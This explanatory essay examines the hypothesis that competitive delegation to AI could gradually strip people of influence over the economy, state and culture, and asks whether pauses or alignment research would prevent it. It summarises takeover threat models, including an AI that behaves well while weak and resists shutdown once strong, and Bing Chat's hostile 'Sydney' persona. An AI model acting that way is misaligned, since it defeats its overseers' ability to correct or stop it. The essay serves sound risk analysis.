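# Why pauses and alignment research alone may not prevent gradual disempowerment by AI

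## What is gradual disempowerment, and what are pauses and alignment research meant to do?

Gradual disempowerment is a hypothesis about how people could lose control of their societies to artificial intelligence (AI) without any AI system trying to take it. The process would begin with ordinary decisions. For example, a company that makes hammers uses AI software to pick suppliers and draft orders, and a purchasing manager approves each order. Then a rival lets the same kind of software place orders on its own, buys steel at better prices and delivers a day sooner. The first company drops the manager's approval to avoid losing customers. The software has done what its owners wanted throughout, and hammers are cheaper. But the manager no longer decides which orders go out, and it would now be costly for the company to give that decision back.

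CBS News, in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, tells a more drastic version of the story. The head of an imaginary Hammer Co. has known the workers' families for years and does not want to fire anyone. But a competitor buys robots and AI agents that work all night, and most customers want only the cheapest hammer, so Hammer Co. replaces its whole staff. Both stories are cases of competitive delegation, in which people hand work or decisions to AI because those who do not would lose to those who do. One such decision hardly matters, but the worry is what happens if most firms, ministries and households keep making them for years.

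### The hypothesis

The term "gradual disempowerment" comes from a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a lasting loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture, caused by many separate acts of delegation to AI. The same six published a version at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. It is a position paper, which argues for a view and does not report an experiment.

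The loss could take a milder or a more severe form. In the milder form, relative disempowerment, people may live well but have less and less influence. Wages shrink towards nothing as a share of the economy, and people live on investments, redistribution or a basic income while growth continues. AI systems make more of the economic decisions and control more of the resources. Kulveit and colleagues draw a cultural parallel with the Indigenous peoples of North America. Many of their artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but their cultures remain marginal within the states around them.

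In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet even their basic needs. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or suppliers might stop making necessities for customers who account for only a tiny share of total spending. The economy could look rich by the usual statistics even as this happened.

It is unclear how bad the relative form would be. Kulveit and colleagues call the economic version an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fall, but they say the cultural version is not obviously bad in itself. Someone who cares mainly about comfort and safety might accept the relative form, but it may not be stable, because people who no longer control anything have little means of protecting the comfort they have.

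Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims, which in plain words run as follows.

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want at present. Nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way by two means. They exert explicit influence when they vote, buy, boycott or strike. They also have implicit influence, because firms need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
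3. If institutions come to need less human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and what the institutions produce may drift away from what people want.
4. Institutions already reward some behaviour that harms people. AI systems may be better than people at earning those rewards, and so do more of the harm.
5. The economy, the state and culture affect one another, so trouble spreads. A company that grows rich by automating can spend the money on lobbying for rules that favour further automation.
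6. If all of them drift together, people would probably end up unable to command resources or influence events, and in the extreme unable to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe, a term that covers human extinction and also any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

The argument depends heavily on implicit influence. If elections and consumer choice alone could keep institutions serving human interests, a collapse in demand for human labour would be a grave economic problem, but voters could deal with it through taxes and transfers. Kulveit and colleagues think that explicit influence has always depended on implicit influence, and that the importance of implicit influence is hard to see because nobody has observed a society without it. This plausibly explains why people might overlook it, but it also means that there is no direct test of the claim. The nearest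 cases are probably states funded by oil revenue. Kulveit told CBS News that such states tend to be authoritarian because they don't rely on most of their citizens for taxes, and that states with AI-run economies and armies could become authoritarian too.

In *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, written about a year after the paper, Krueger admits some confusion about what the term covers. He notes that the paper both introduces a concept and argues that gradual disempowerment could happen and be catastrophic, and that discussion tends to conflate the two. A person can find the concept useful and still think the outcome unlikely. Popular use has also widened the term. CBS News's description includes the decay of human skills and thinking, but Krueger says he does not fully understand or accept the concern about lost skills, or see why it must lead to total disempowerment.

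### How it differs from a takeover or a coup

Most work on catastrophic risk from AI has focused on a more sudden danger. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by an AI system far more capable than any human, either kills everyone or permanently cripples civilisation. The argument for it is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, including a harmful or pointless one, and that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. A system with the wrong goal might therefore behave well while it is weak and act against people once it is strong enough to win.

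Gradual disempowerment does not require such a system. The hammer company's ordering software has no hidden aims for an engineer to find. People may also lose control gradually rather than on a particular day, which would leave no obvious moment for an emergency response.

A deliberate seizure of power by a few people is also different, because people plan it and benefit from it. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economic debate has often focused on AI concentrating power in a small group. They ask readers to also consider that much of the power could pass to AI systems, at the expense of humans in general. In that case, the executives who dropped the approval step could also lose power, because a competitor may later find that it can do without executives.

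The boundaries between these scenarios are not sharp. Krueger places gradual disempowerment on a spectrum with "rogue AI" (systems that escape human control and act against people), because much of a handover to AI could result from carelessness. He also thinks the two could happen together. Competition might push firms and governments to delegate more to AI and to race towards more powerful systems, until one of those systems goes rogue. As for seizure by the few, one reader who commented on Krueger's list wanted to extend the argument to the rich and powerful people who run companies and governments, who may not care much about everyone else. The reader proposes spreading AI-derived power as widely as possible, which would do little about gradual disempowerment that nobody directs.

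### Earlier versions

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a civilisation "going out with a whimper". In this scenario, machine learning makes it far easier to pursue what people can measure, such as reported crime or quarterly profit, than what they care about, such as safety or useful products. Human reasoning gradually loses its influence over where society is heading. Christiano presented this as a problem for a world that fails to solve intent alignment, which is roughly the task of building AI systems that try to do what their users want.

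*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes a hypothetical "production web" in which companies automate their management and then their workforces. Companies that keep human workers quickly fall behind, and the automated firms in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing come to trade mainly with one another. Together these firms can run without human input, and no single company is responsible for the result.

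Kasirzadeh contrasts the decisive hypothesis with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms from AI, such as disinformation, surveillance and job losses, weaken a society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe requires neither a trigger nor a collapse, and in their milder scenario the economy is booming at the end.

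The largest change since 2019 is in the role of misaligned AI. In Christiano's version, AI systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, so solving intent alignment would remove at least that problem. Critch and Russell later moved away from this view, writing that most research on society-wide risks had dealt with the misalignment of a single advanced system, and that harm can also arise from interactions between many systems or from the misuse of aligned ones. Kulveit and colleagues go further, arguing that institutions could drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows its instructions.

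### What alignment research and pauses are for

An AI system is aligned if it does what its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, intends. The ordering software's principal, for example, is the hammer company. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word "alignment" to whole societies. That can cause confusion in a debate about whether alignment is enough, so it is clearer to use the word only for AI systems and to say that institutions serve, or fail to serve, human interests.

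Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems do what their principals, the people or organisations they act for, intend, and on checking that they do. Researchers try, for instance, to train systems to be honest and to detect bad behaviour before release. They are mostly concerned with a sudden danger, in which a capable system pursues aims of its own. Success would also reduce ordinary accidents at companies that use AI, because their software would follow instructions reliably. But aligning each system with its principal does not settle who the principals should be, or whether many principals who each get what they ask for will like the combined result.

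A pause is a temporary stop to training more capable AI systems, often enforced by limits on computing power. In *Stop AI Now*, Krueger says many people picture the leading AI companies suddenly stopping research and development, sending their researchers on holiday and halting their big training runs. The campaign group PauseAI, in *Mitigating pause failures*, calls for a pause in developing large, general AI models because it believes the chance of catastrophe soon is already high enough to justify one. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise treats restraint mainly as a response to scenarios in which people lose control of AI.

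Krueger reports a common argument among people who work on AI safety that the whole point of a pause is to do more alignment research, so it should come late, when researchers have more advanced models to study and to help with the work. He disagrees that a pause should come late, because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. Besides buying time for this research, a pause holds back the capabilities of the AI systems that firms and governments can buy, which directly affects how many people those systems could replace. An argument that alignment is not enough therefore does not automatically count against pauses, as it would if they only bought time for alignment research.

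An indefinite halt is a more demanding proposal. It would be enforced with no end date, and governments would lift it only once stated conditions were met. The proposal therefore does not depend on researchers finishing their work by a deadline.

### Who claims what

People sometimes summarize all this as the single claim that neither pauses nor alignment research would prevent gradual disempowerment, but the claim about pauses and the claim about alignment research have different origins.

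In their 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues write that methods of aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient" to prevent gradual disempowerment, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. They do not call alignment research useless. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly includes the view that current technical plans are "necessary but not sufficient". A reply included in the post flatly disagrees, saying that gradual disempowerment is exactly the sort of thing that corrigibility would solve. Corrigibility is, roughly, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down, but researchers use the word in several senses and the reply relies on one of them.

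Kulveit and colleagues do not discuss a pause in training, so the claim that pauses may not prevent gradual disempowerment is not theirs. They propose measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and studying how whole societies of humans and AI systems could keep serving human interests. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and because countries that forgo AI may fall behind those that do not. The same reasoning could apply to a pause, but their examples are rules about use, such as mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue. A rule about training would bind AI developers instead of every firm that uses AI, and might be easier or harder to enforce.

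Not all six authors doubt that stopping would help. Krueger objects to a pause by the United States alone that would expire after a few months or years, and he adds that solving alignment as people usually conceive it "may not be enough". His *Stop AI* calls for an "indefinite global pause", indefinite in the sense just given, and lists mass unemployment and the destruction of democracy among the dangers that would justify it even if there were no risk of extinction. Critch and Russell also give this view some support. In their analysis of the production web, one of the steps to disaster is that people fail to agree on when and how much to slow down or shut down the technology's advance.

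Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could gradually lose influence through many small changes in how institutions work, without any single transformative advance in AI. If the systems already on sale can drive those changes, pausing the training of better ones would not stop the process. But the most severe outcomes they describe involve AI that outperforms people at nearly every kind of mental work, and a pause that began early enough would prevent such systems from existing for as long as it held. The case against relying on a pause therefore depends on how much firms and governments could delegate to the systems they have when it starts.

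## How could people lose influence when each decision to delegate makes sense?

When the hammer company stops requiring its manager's approval, it loses one check on one kind of order, and nobody outside the company has much reason to notice. Decisions like this add up to a lasting loss of influence only if together they remove much of institutions' need for people, and people can't win their influence back another way, such as through an election. Kulveit and colleagues make this case separately for the economy, the state and culture, and argue that losses in one lead to losses in the others.

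Most of what people stand to lose is implicit influence, which works without anyone intending it. An employer keeps a workshop safe because trained staff are hard to replace, and a general hesitates to give an order that conscripts might refuse. Neither group has organised or made demands. In ordinary times this makes implicit influence more dependable than a strike, but it lasts only while people are needed.

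### The economy

In the modern economy, people mostly produce things for other people. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) for over a century, and consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70%, according to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite. Much of that spending comes out of wages. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas find it worth their while to supply it, and she can pay them mainly because somebody else needs her work. The explicit influence she has through what she buys therefore depends on the implicit influence she has because others need her work.

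Suppose firms come to need much less human labour. Workers can then no longer gain much by threatening to strike or leave. They also can't hold back industries they find repugnant by refusing to work in them, because those industries can use AI instead. People have less to spend, so firms have less reason to make things for them. The money goes to whoever owns the machines, and firms produce what those owners want. Kulveit and colleagues think almost all economic activity might eventually serve AI operations, such as building vast computing infrastructure.

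The two percentages show how closely the roles of worker and customer are linked today, but not how far consumer spending would fall if wages fell, because people also live on pensions, property and government payments. Income from capital could grow while income from work shrinks, though it might not give people the same influence.

Firms have several reasons to switch to AI besides the price of the work. A company can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay social security contributions for human workers and follow rules on minimum wages and safety, and few equivalent rules apply to AI. And if people expect AI to do most translation soon, students have little reason to train as translators and publishers have little reason to train them. A few years later there are fewer good human translators, so publishers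 need AI more than they otherwise would have.

Firms can delegate decisions as well as labour. They already use software to help choose staff, investments and suppliers, and shoppers rely on automated recommendations. A manager who can check forty orders a day cannot review every order from a system that places forty thousand. The company could slow the system to her pace, but it would lose much of the benefit it paid for.

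### The state

Governments also need people. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more inclusive and responsive largely because they relied on their citizens for resources. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to give its soldiers political rights. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education and the rule of law while still autocracies, and Kulveit and colleagues consider these investments a substantial cause of their transition to democracy two generations later.

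They describe three main ties between rulers and the population:

- **Taxes.** Most governments live largely on what their citizens produce, and collecting taxes depends on most people paying without being forced to. If AI systems did most of the work, the revenue would come from the profits of the companies that run them.
- **Soldiers and police.** Even a totalitarian ruler needs human agents, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would reduce the number of people whose loyalty matters, and could also help a government to stop protests before they grow.
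- **Officials.** People write, interpret and apply the law, and they use discretion when they do. An AI system that a government controls has no personal convictions and builds no power base of its own.

Each change could have benefits. Automated administration might reduce petty corruption and crime and speed up services, so both honest reformers and would-be dictators could want it. Elections could continue while politicians increasingly asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. Citizens would then find it harder to understand or challenge the results.

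Competition between states adds pressure to delegate. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note that no authority stands above states, so each must look after its own strength. They observe that a state's influence used to rest on its wealth and population. AI that can automate labour turns capital into something like a workforce, so a country's power may come to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many advanced chips it has to run them. If that is right, a government loses one of its reasons to keep a large population healthy, educated and loyal.

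Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that runs on AI with oil-funded states, which political scientists call "rentier states". They reason that people who pay little tax take less part in politics, while the government can use the oil money to keep the army and the social elite loyal. The political scientist Michael Ross reviewed the evidence on oil wealth's political effects in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2013). He concludes that oil wealth makes authoritarian regimes more durable and increases certain types of corruption, according to *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Climate Diplomacy's summary of the review.

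Other political scientists dispute how much oil explains. Researchers have considered whether oil harms democracy, helps it or makes no difference. Brookings' *Book Review* of Ross's 2012 book *The Oil Curse* notes that several important publications had cast doubt on the harmful effects, and treats the book partly as a reply to them. Countries with oil also differ from countries without it in many other ways, so comparing the two groups cannot by itself show that an oil-rich autocracy would have become a democracy without the oil.

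The finding also only partly supports the argument Kulveit and colleagues use it for, because it shows that oil keeps existing autocrats in power, not that it turns democracies into autocracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. The comparison therefore supports the worry that AI revenue could entrench authoritarian governments more than the worry that established democracies would stop listening to their voters.

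The comparison with oil states could also understate how much influence people would lose, because oil replaces only the taxes. The ruler of an oil state still needs people to staff the police, the army and the ministries, and AI might replace many of them too. But AI revenue might come from companies whose owners can bargain with the government, as taxpayers did in the past, so the government would still depend on some people, though perhaps not many.

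### Culture

Culture here includes beliefs, customs and values as well as art and media. Kulveit and colleagues treat it as an evolutionary process in which some ideas spread and others die out, with people as their hosts. A recipe or a way of settling disputes tends to spread because it helps those who adopt it. Harmful ideas can also spread, through fear or force, but they have survived only if the harm was limited. If a whole village came to believe it should slaughter its cattle and stop planting crops, it would starve or lose out to its neighbours, and the belief would mostly disappear with it.

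This was always a weak safeguard, because ideologies that led to slavery and genocide lasted long enough to do enormous harm. But ideas still needed living people to hold them and pass them on.

AI could loosen that limit, because AI systems can also store, rewrite, recommend and pass on ideas. An idea could then keep spreading because AI systems reproduce it easily, even if it ruined the people who believed it. People have learned slowly to recognise spam, propaganda bots and addictive feeds, and they would have less time to learn if AI could quickly test thousands of versions of a message and keep the most persuasive ones.

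Kulveit and colleagues give one early example. In 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat sometimes took on a volatile and occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers reported on them, and companies trained later models on data that included the text. Kulveit and colleagues report that unrelated models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, slip into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. They accept that the harm was small. Sydney also spread because human readers found it fascinating, so the example shows less independence from people than it might seem to.

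The decisions behind this shift are as reasonable as the hammer company's. An AI companion is available and patient at three in the morning, and an AI tutor costs far less than a human one. Once most of a person's friends find their news and entertainment through AI systems, someone who refuses to use them misses much of what those friends talk about.

The part about culture is the most speculative of the argument's three parts. The old limit would disappear entirely only if AI systems could keep running without people to pay for them. At present, customers and investors fund the companies that run chatbots, so an idea that ruined the customers would eventually reduce revenue. How far culture could drift from human interests therefore depends partly on what happens in the economy.

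### How the losses spread

The economy, the state and culture can keep one another in check, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can just as easily spread harmful influence. Voters who lose their jobs can elect a government that taxes automated firms, and readers who dislike AI-written news can cancel their subscriptions. As an example of harmful influence, Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which for decades used its profits to influence both the law and public attitudes to smoking.

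For the hammer makers, the spread might go as follows. The automated companies earn more and spend some of the profit lobbying against a rule that would require human approval of large orders. The government has a reason to listen because it now gets more of its revenue from these companies and less from taxes on wages. Voters hear about the proposed rule through AI assistants and social media feeds, many of them owned by firms that would lose from it. The rule fails, and more companies automate. These steps don't require a conspiracy, and most of them already happen in ordinary politics.

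Using one system to repair another also has a drawback. If the government replaces lost wages with payments, people depend more on the government while it depends less on them. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates losses spreading between the three systems, but the dates in the simulation come from its assumptions, not from measurements.

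If firms automate while the state still needs workers, soldiers and taxpayers, people are in a strong position to demand a response. For the losses to spread faster than people can correct them, either the state must stop needing people at about the same time as firms do, or the automated firms' political influence must grow faster than public anger. Kulveit and colleagues show that checks between systems can fail, but not that they would. In their tobacco example, many governments did eventually restrict advertising and smoking. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those governments still needed healthy workers and taxpayers, and that AI might change this.

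### A game with two companies

People could keep delegating even if they saw that they would lose influence as a result. A simple game with made-up numbers shows how.

Two hammer companies each decide whether to keep or remove human sign-off on the orders that their AI systems place. The payoffs include money and the value that the people in each company put on staying in charge, so both companies take the loss of control into account. In each cell, the company's payoff comes first and its rival's second.

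| | Rival keeps sign-off | Rival removes sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps sign-off** | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| **Company removes sign-off** | 14, 4 | 8, 8 |

If the rival keeps sign-off, the company gets 10 by keeping it too and 14 by removing it, because it can take some of the rival's customers. If the rival removes sign-off, the company gets 4 by keeping its own and 8 by removing it. The company therefore gains 4 by removing sign-off, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both remove sign-off and give up control. Neither wins customers from the other, and each ends up with 8 instead of the 10 it would have had if both had kept sign-off.

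This is a prisoner's dilemma, game theory's standard example of individually sensible choices that leave everyone involved worse off. Better information would not help, because both companies already know everything in the table. An informal agreement would not help either, because each company would still gain 4 by breaking it.

The game leaves out the customers, who may well get cheaper hammers. Competition often hurts rival companies but benefits everyone else, which is usually a good reason to want it. So the game cannot show that society loses when the companies remove sign-off. To show that, we would also need to show that many such decisions together take away influence that is worth more than the cheaper goods.

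### How strong is the competition?

The result depends on customers moving quickly to the company that removes sign-off. If most customers instead stay with the brand they know, the only company to remove sign-off might get 9 instead of 14, and the only company to keep it might get 9 instead of 4. With those numbers, keeping sign-off is better whatever the rival does, and both companies stay at 10. This is the weakest point in the argument for gradual disempowerment, because the conclusion depends on how strong competition is, which probably varies a great deal between industries. For example, a hospital with no competitor nearby faces much less competitive pressure than an online retailer.

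*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a related trap for any number of firms. In the model, firms lose sales when they replace workers, because the workers were also customers. Each firm keeps all the savings from its own layoffs but bears only part of the lost sales, while its competitors bear the rest.

In their illustrative example, scaled to a wage of $100 per task, AI does the same task for $30, so a firm that automates it saves $70, before the cost of fitting the AI system into its operations. The worker who loses the job recovers $30 of the lost income elsewhere and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales for each automated task. With seven equal firms, the one that automates the task bears only $5 of that loss.

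The rest of the calculation compares what each firm chooses with what would suit them all. Let *s* be the saving per task ($70), *ℓ* the lost sales per task ($35), *N* the number of firms and *k* a measure of how quickly further tasks become harder to automate. When the results lie between 0 and 100%, the formulas are:

- each firm, acting alone, automates a share of its tasks equal to (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*;
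- the share that would give the firms the highest total profit is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*;
- the difference between the two is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*.

When *k* is 100, seven firms each automate 65% of their tasks, although 35% would be most profitable for them as a group. As the number of firms grows, this share approaches 70%, twice the most profitable level. The firms know this in advance and still automate too much, for the same reason as in the hammer game.

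Under the same formulas, the trap disappears for a monopolist, which bears the whole $35 itself and stops at 35%. The difference also falls to zero if displaced workers recover all their lost income, because the industry then loses no sales.

This is theory, with no estimate of how strong the effect is in any real industry. The basic version also assumes that AI produces no more than the workers did, and it measures workers' welfare by their income, which leaves out any benefit from lower prices. The loss it describes is a loss of sales, and preventing that loss may not preserve human control. A displaced worker who receives a government payment equal to her old wage buys as much as before, but she does not regain her implicit influence, because her employer no longer needs her. Weak competition gives the people who run a company more freedom to keep humans in charge, but no reason to do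 so. The monopolist limits automation to protect its own profit, and it still automates about a third of its tasks.

### Does AI replace nearly all human work?

The argument also depends on AI replacing people in most kinds of work. Past technologies took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into others. If that continues, institutions will still need people, and implicit influence will survive in a different form. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI is different because it could compete with people at nearly all mental work, including the work that people would otherwise move into.

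*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes the conditions under which wages would rise and then collapse. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task humans can. The paper models work as a very large number of small tasks and measures each task's complexity by how much computation a machine needs to do it. As computing improves, machines can do increasingly complex tasks. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one kind holds back all production.

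At first, automation raises wages. Machines do their share of the tasks cheaply, the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck, and employers pay more for them. But each advance also leaves workers with fewer tasks that only they can do. Eventually there are too many workers for those tasks, and some must do work that machines can do equally well. From then on, workers earn only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

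Wages can fall suddenly. In one of Korinek and Suh's calculations, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour. Wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then soon drop by about 85%. By the time machines can do 91% of tasks, labour is no longer scarce. More capital postpones the drop because each worker then has more machinery to complement.

Whether wages collapse for good depends mainly on whether human work has a maximum complexity. If it does, machines eventually reach that maximum and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. Korinek and Suh find a maximum plausible because the human brain has finite computing power. If there is no maximum, wages can rise forever, provided that the share of tasks only people can do shrinks slowly enough for investment to keep up. With the values Korinek and Suh chose to illustrate their model, which are not a forecast,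 the limit on how fast that share can shrink is 18% a year.

They simulate four cases, which Korinek also summarises for a wider audience in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024).

| Scenario | Assumption about work | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No maximum complexity; the share of tasks only people can do shrinks by 1% a year | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
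| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of harder ones remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the last case, a collapse in demand for labour might be temporary, and workers would regain some bargaining power as investment caught up. The danger of gradual disempowerment would then lie in what firms and governments did in the meantime, for instance if they changed the law while workers were weak.

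Other versions of the model are less encouraging. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, labour eventually stops being scarce, even if some tasks always remain for people. If workers differ in skill, a shrinking minority could earn more and more while everyone else's wages collapse. Average pay might then look healthy even though institutions needed very few people.

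Wages are also an imperfect guide to influence. When Korinek and Suh assume that AI speeds up technological progress, wages recover and grow rapidly, but labour's share of output still declines. Workers get richer while the economy depends less on them, which resembles relative disempowerment. In the basic model, a single representative household supplies all the labour and owns all the capital, so it grows richer even when its wages collapse. The model therefore cannot show what would happen to people who own no capital, or whether owners would keep control of what they own.

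Some parts of the argument hold even if AI doesn't replace nearly all work. A ruler who could automate the police and the army would depend much less on the population, even if the country still needed millions of nurses and builders. Those workers could still strike, but the ruler would have less to fear if they did.

People could also decide to keep some jobs for humans even when machines can do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and mention priests, judges and lawmakers. With enough of them, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing. Judges and lawmakers also exercise authority directly, so keeping those jobs human would preserve some human authority as well as wages. But in a simulation where a planner holds back automation to maximize wage growth, the lost output is small at first and eventually approaches 100% of what the economy could have produced. A country that made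 this choice alone would face the hammer company's problem, and its rivals' advantage would grow every year.

Wages rise in the early years of both the business-as-usual and baseline AGI scenarios, so we can't tell from rising wages today whether people will remain necessary or soon won't be.

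## Is human influence over work and decisions already falling?

The hammer company can use AI, cut jobs or take decisions away from people, and it can do any one of these without the others. If its purchasing manager lets software draft orders but checks each one, the company is using AI and she has lost no influence. If her assistant then leaves and isn't replaced, the company has one fewer job, but she still decides what to buy. If the software starts placing the orders itself, she may keep her job and salary but no longer make the decisions. Gradual disempowerment is a hypothesis about this last kind of change happening across a society until people cannot reverse it.

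Most of the available statistics are about AI use and jobs, such as business surveys of how many firms use AI and payroll counts of workers. The job figures are relevant because people have implicit influence only while institutions need their work. But they are indirect evidence, because employment could stay high while people lost control of decisions, or fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Pay

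American workers now receive a smaller share of what businesses produce than at any time since records began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), the US government's labour statistics agency, defines this labour share as the percentage of output that goes to workers as compensation. It was 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quartz (2026). (The figure of around 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite is a share of GDP, so the two are not comparable.)

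The share has probably fallen further since. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Sector* (2026) series shows it shrinking at an annual rate of 4.9% in the second quarter and 2.9% in the third. These relative declines would bring the share from 53.7% to between 52% and 53%, though the two series cover slightly different sets of businesses.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to AI. The share was 65% in the early 1950s, according to a chart from Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, and it was falling long before firms could buy chatbots. If AI were already replacing much labour, we would also expect output per hour to be growing unusually fast. Growth was fast in the year to the first quarter of 2026, at 2.8%, but Quartz reports that it has averaged 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, the same as the average since 1947. In the second quarter, output rose 1.7% while hours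 worked rose only 0.3%. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) lists AI as one possible reason for the gap, along with other efficiency gains and better use of existing staff.

Even if AI alone caused a fall in workers' share of income, we would learn little from it about who makes decisions. Profits can grow faster than wages while employers need their staff as much as ever. The hypothesis predicts a falling share, but so do several less worrying explanations.

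### Young workers

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, an August 2026 update of a study from a year earlier. They used records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at a time. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and compared employment in each group since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

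The study found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

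Employers opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them, and the rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell. Jobs in less exposed occupations grew, so total employment in the age group dropped by only about 2%. A gap of this size can therefore open without a jump in unemployment among recent graduates, and the absence of a jump would not disprove the gap.

The gap may have causes other than AI. Fortune (2026) reports that critics responded to the original study immediately, with Google economists blaming interest rates. Remote work is another possible explanation, because many of the jobs most exposed to AI are also easy to do from home, and firms may be reluctant to hire beginners they can't train in person. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, adjusting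 for each rival factor separately and then for all of them together. Their measure of remote work came from two other economists, Lambert and Schindler. The table gives the results for workers aged 22 to 25 in firms with records going back to 2018.

| Adjustment | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 percentage points lower |
| Interest rates | 17.8 points lower |
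| Remote work | 15.2 points lower |
| Share of workers with a college education | 9.1 points lower |
| All three | 8.0 points lower |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, remote work explains a small part, and education explains about half. The last two estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero by the usual 95% standard. The education result is hard to interpret because graduates do much of the work that language models are good at. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues say, education could be a rival explanation or the route by which AI has its effect.

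AI probably accounts for some of the employment gap between exposed and less exposed occupations, but these data cannot show how much. The two groups had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs, than in national surveys. However, exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later decline is not just a return to normal. The decline is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them.

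The hiring gap may matter most for gradual disempowerment if it leads to a shortage of experts, as in the earlier example of the translators. A firm that hires no junior accountants now may have few senior ones in twenty years who can tell when the software is wrong, even if nobody loses a job to AI. The payroll data can't show whether this will happen.

### Inside an AI company

AI companies can use their own systems before anyone else, so they may give an early view of how people delegate work to AI. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, has begun to publish an index of how much of its own research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the index, which uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from level 0, where AI has no part in the work, to level 5, where it works with no human involved. At level 3, AI does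 large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and no area had reached level 5.

Anthropic calculated the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. The label is also easy to misread, because a researcher who tells Claude to test an idea and then judges the results has handed over most of the labour but still chose the idea and decides what to do next. So the index shows a rapid rise in delegated tasks,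 which would be a step towards losing influence only if researchers also handed over those choices.

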